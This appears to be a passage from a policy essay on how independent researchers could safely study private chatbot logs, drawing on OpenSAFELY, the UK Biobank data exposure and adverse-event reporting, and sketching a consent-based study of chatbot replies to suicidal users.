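1. The researchers pass a course in handling confidential data, as Clifton Rise Family Practice's *The NHS OpenSAFELY Data Analytics Service*, a notice for patients, explains. Their project also needs ethical review and approval.
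2. They write their analysis code using randomly generated dummy records and publish it online.
3. They send the code to the secure zone, where the companies that store the GP records already hold them. It runs there automatically, and the researchers never see a patient's record.
4. They review the resulting tables and graphs inside the system and request their release. OpenSAFELY lets nothing out that might identify a person or even a small group.
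5. A public website shows every job, what it does, who requested it and when, as the Bennett Institute (2025) describes.

Public money pays for the system, and NHS England is legally responsible for the data. Patients who have opted out of research are automatically excluded. By early 2025 the system was supporting 181 projects from 30 organisations, so strict controls needn't prevent extensive research.

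UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, shows what can happen when researchers can take data out. In April 2026 someone offered de-identified UK Biobank data for sale on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba. The data had gone to three research institutions, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) confirms that someone had removed the data from the charity's cloud platform in breach of the agreement with the researchers.

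PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* reports that UK Biobank responded to the exposure by suspending all access and limiting the size of the files researchers could export. UK Biobank also plans to introduce an automated check on exports around the end of 2026. The researchers' promise not to pass the data on had not prevented the exposure, so a system for chat logs should make copying technically difficult from the start.

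### Why chat logs are harder than health records

A researcher can count heart attacks in GP records without reading them, because doctors enter most diagnoses as standard codes. Chat logs have no such codes. A language model can label the conversations, but someone has to read some of them to check the labels. A secure environment for chat logs therefore needs a second, stricter level of access, where a few trained people can read selected conversations on a screen but can't download them.

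Random blood pressure readings are good enough as dummy data for testing code, but neither simulated users nor the public WildChat conversations that Anthropic's partners practised on are a reliable substitute for private chats.

The labelling model has to run inside the environment, or researchers would be sending private chats to another company. If they train a model on the logs, it may memorise passages, so the operator would have to check it before release like any other result. Written results need more care than tables, because the operator can merge a group of three people in a table into a larger one, but a single distinctive phrase in a text may identify its writer.

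Long histories raise the risk further. Anthropic assumes that an attacker gains little by combining its studies, because each uses a different random sample. It says it would revisit that assumption if it supported research that follows people over time, which safety researchers want. A query log would help by showing when a researcher had searched for a name or a village.

Anthropic's pilot is the closest existing example of such a system for chat logs, although outsiders never had direct access to the company's system. Anthropic paid for the analysis, and its Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what to share. The company found the process slow and resource-intensive, and considers this an obstacle to expanding the pilot.

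### A repository of adverse events

Moore and colleagues asked providers to share data about harmful and borderline cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists four things the designers of any such reporting system must specify: which events to report, what information to include about each event, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. It cites VAERS, the US system that collects reports of possible side effects after vaccination.

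For chatbots, reportable events could include a death, a suicide attempt, a psychotic episode or an act of violence after heavy use. A report should give the dates, the model version and the type of product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) distinguishes general-purpose chatbots, companions with a persona and voice assistants, which differ in their features and behaviour. Providers would have to report cases they learn about, while reporting would be voluntary for users, families and doctors. A health authority would receive the full reports and publish statistics.

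The report should leave out the conversation itself unless the user agrees to include it. The authority could ask the provider to preserve the log for a few months while it contacts the user.

Existing collections, such as the Human Line Project and the AI Incident Database, depend on people who happen to know about them. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, points out that most people have never heard of either, so coverage is very uneven. Even a well-known repository couldn't measure risk by counting reports. Suppose it received 300 reports about ChatGPT and 50 about a companion app with 20 million users. The app's rate would be 2.5 reports per million users, ten times ChatGPT's rate of 0.25. Part of that gap might still reflect how readily each product's users report problems.

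Morrin (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, proposes that doctors file a short report whenever they suspect that a chatbot contributed to an episode, and invite the patient to donate the transcripts. Ideally, they would also link the transcripts to later hospital admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. This method would miss people who never see a doctor, and doctors would need to ask about chatbots routinely.

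Lawmakers could ease providers' fear of lawsuits by specifying that reporting a case is not an admission of fault, as long as victims can still use the underlying evidence in court.

### An independent body for many studies

The Center for Humane Technology wants providers to build a shared query system, and it wants large independent collections of donated chats. It models the query system on Sentinel, the US drug regulator's system for monitoring drug safety. Researchers using Sentinel send a question to the hospitals and insurers that hold the records and receive only the answers. An independent body could similarly send several providers the same question, such as how often their chatbots mention a helpline after a user explicitly states suicidal intent.

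This would avoid creating a new store of private chats, but each provider would be analysing its own product. The body would need the right to inspect a sample of labelled conversations on the provider's premises. The Center for Humane Technology acknowledges that the plan depends on the companies being willing to take part.

A collection of donated logs doesn't need that willingness. Donors would upload their histories once, and the body would store their contact details separately from their chats and decide which studies could use the chats. People wouldn't have to donate repeatedly, and researchers could compare the chatbots that the same person uses. The AI Observatory, which covers 52 models according to Guo, is a step in this direction, but it can't ask new questions of the donors in its existing datasets.

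The Center for Humane Technology named UK Biobank as a model in August 2026, four months after the Alibaba listing. UK Biobank is still good evidence that many people will volunteer data for research, but OpenSAFELY's technical controls are a better model for storing chats. The body's founding documents should also forbid it from ever selling the logs. If it closes, they should require it to delete the logs or ask donors to approve a new custodian, so that a bankruptcy court couldn't treat the logs as an asset.

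### What a user should be able to check

Few users will read a security audit, but they can check whether an organisation does what it promised. A trustworthy system would offer them at least the following:

| Practice | What a user could look up |
|---|---|
| Public register | Every approved study, every refusal, who refused and why |
| Plain statement of purpose | One paragraph on what the researchers want to learn and whether people will read chats |
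| Published data-use agreement | What the researchers may and may not do |
| Donors on the deciding body | Their names or roles, and how the body voted |
| Notice of new uses | A message before a second study begins, with time to decline |
| Penalties for re-identification | The rules, and each case in which the body applied them |
| Fixed end date | The day of deletion, and confirmation afterwards |

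Several of these measures already exist separately. OpenSAFELY publishes its approved projects, Stanford has published its agreement for *DelusionEval*, and Karnam and colleagues set a time limit for deletion.

Refusals are the most important addition to the register. A single refusal may protect users, but a record of all refusals would show patterns. If a provider refused nine of ten safety studies but only one of ten economic studies with the same privacy protections, it would struggle to justify its decisions on privacy grounds.

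Penalties should fall on institutions as well as individuals, because institutions can train and supervise their staff. UK Biobank suspended access for a major US university after finding that one of its researchers had been careless with data. The suspension is harsh on the researcher's colleagues, but it gives other universities a reason to handle data carefully. In the UK, it can also be a crime to knowingly re-identify someone from de-identified data without permission from the organisation responsible for the data.

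Donors who sit on the deciding body should have real influence over its decisions. If they held only two of twelve seats, the other members could always outvote them, so the rules might require approval from at least half of the donor members for any study in which people read conversations.

### A study of how a chatbot answers suicidal users

Suppose a team wants to know how often a chatbot replies harmfully to adults who write about suicide, and whether its replies get worse in long conversations. In this design, an independent body holds donated logs in a secure environment, and donors, the provider and the body can each refuse at different stages.

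| Stage | Donor | Provider | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Donor members can vote no | Can object on security grounds or decline to supply extra data | Can reject the study |
| Donation | Can decline or leave out chats | Can refuse to show the invitation, but can't block exports | Can stop recruitment |
| Analysis | Can withdraw | No veto | Can stop a query or suspend a researcher |
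| Publication | Can refuse quotation | Can point out errors, but has no veto | Can hold back identifying results |
| Deletion | Can ask for it early | No veto | Can refuse an extension |

The team first publishes its question, the data it needs and its definition of a harmful reply. The university's ethics board and the independent body must both approve the study. The provider has 15 days to raise security concerns, and the independent body decides whether they justify a change. If the provider won't supply its safety flags or exact model versions, the body records the refusal and the study continues with ordinary exports.

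The provider then invites a random sample of adult users. It shouldn't single out people whose chats it has flagged, because someone invited just after writing about suicide would realize that she was being watched. If 3% of donors had written about suicide in the past year, which is only a guess, 5,000 donors would provide 150 relevant histories. At the Pennsylvania study's completion rate, the team would need about 18,500 eligible people to get 5,000 donations.

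If each of the 150 donors gave one conversation and 10% of the conversations contained harmful replies, the margin of error would be about 4.8 percentage points, so the true rate among such donors would probably lie between 5% and 15%. That is precise enough to show a serious problem but not to detect a small improvement in the next model. Doctors could recruit another 100 patients after a crisis, as Morrin suggests. The team would report on this group separately, since it would include far more severe cases than a random sample.

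Each donor sees on her own device what the software would send, with passages about other people flagged for possible removal. She also answers a short questionnaire and decides separately whether to link her health records. Two weeks later the body asks her to confirm her donation. If she doesn't, it deletes her log without passing it to the researchers.

Someone may donate while still in danger. The invitation has to say clearly that the study isn't a crisis service, and the donation page should list helplines. A clinician employed by the body should also review, within a day, any recent message about a suicide plan. Donors need to know in advance that the clinician may contact them, even though this will put some people off.

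Inside the secure environment, a language model searches for relevant conversations. Two clinicians read those, along with a random sample of the rest to see what the model missed. They judge each reply in context and note how far into the conversation it came. They shouldn't automatically count a chatbot's refusal to talk as safe. Morrin notes that in psychotherapy, premature endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and that sudden disconnections from a crisis line can interrupt help. So the team also records whether the chatbot ended the conversation and whether the user came back.

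Before anything leaves the environment, the body merges small groups and removes recognisable details. The researchers publish no quotation without the writer's permission. The provider gets 30 days to point out factual errors or a security hole, after which the researchers publish even if the provider dislikes the results.

A donor can withdraw at any time, and the body then deletes her log. If she withdraws before the final analysis, she is also removed from the results, but after that the published counts stay the same. Three years after the study begins, the body deletes all logs and backups and tells donors it has done so. A second team should repeat the main analysis before then. The code, definitions and counts remain public.

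### Objections and replies

Requiring consent excludes many of the people most at risk. Some have died, some are too ill to agree, and this design leaves out children. Clinicians can reach some patients after they recover, but no volunteer study will reach everyone. A small random sample of conversations, collected without individual consent, could show how much donors differ from other users. EU law may allow vetted researchers to do this. If 6% of donors' conversations contained harmful replies, compared with 10% in the random sample, researchers would know that donation studies make the chatbot look safer than it is.

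A central store of chats about suicide would attract thieves, and lawyers could subpoena its contents. The body can limit the damage by storing only the conversations a study needs and deleting them on time. For some questions, it could use the Sentinel approach and store nothing. In the United States, researchers can also obtain a Certificate of Confidentiality, which protects identifiable research data from most legal demands but doesn't cover the provider's own copy. A court stopped OpenAI from deleting chats in 2025, so the body should also tell donors that a court order could override a deletion date.

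Anthropic's pilot and OpenAI's research exchange both depend on provider funding, which can compromise research even when nobody interferes with the results. A levy on providers, paid into a common fund they don't control, would be better. One cent a year for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users would raise $12 million. Providers could still lobby to reduce the levy after an unwelcome study, so lawmakers should set the rate for several years at a time.

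Small teams may find all this too expensive. Training, approval and secure computing cost money before a project produces anything, and a well-known university can cope with a six-month delay more easily than a charity with one researcher. A shared environment should help, because the body pays for security once and teams can reuse each other's published code. The body could also offer free computing time to small projects and a faster procedure for studies that only count things. Studies in which people read conversations should still get the full review, whatever the team's size.
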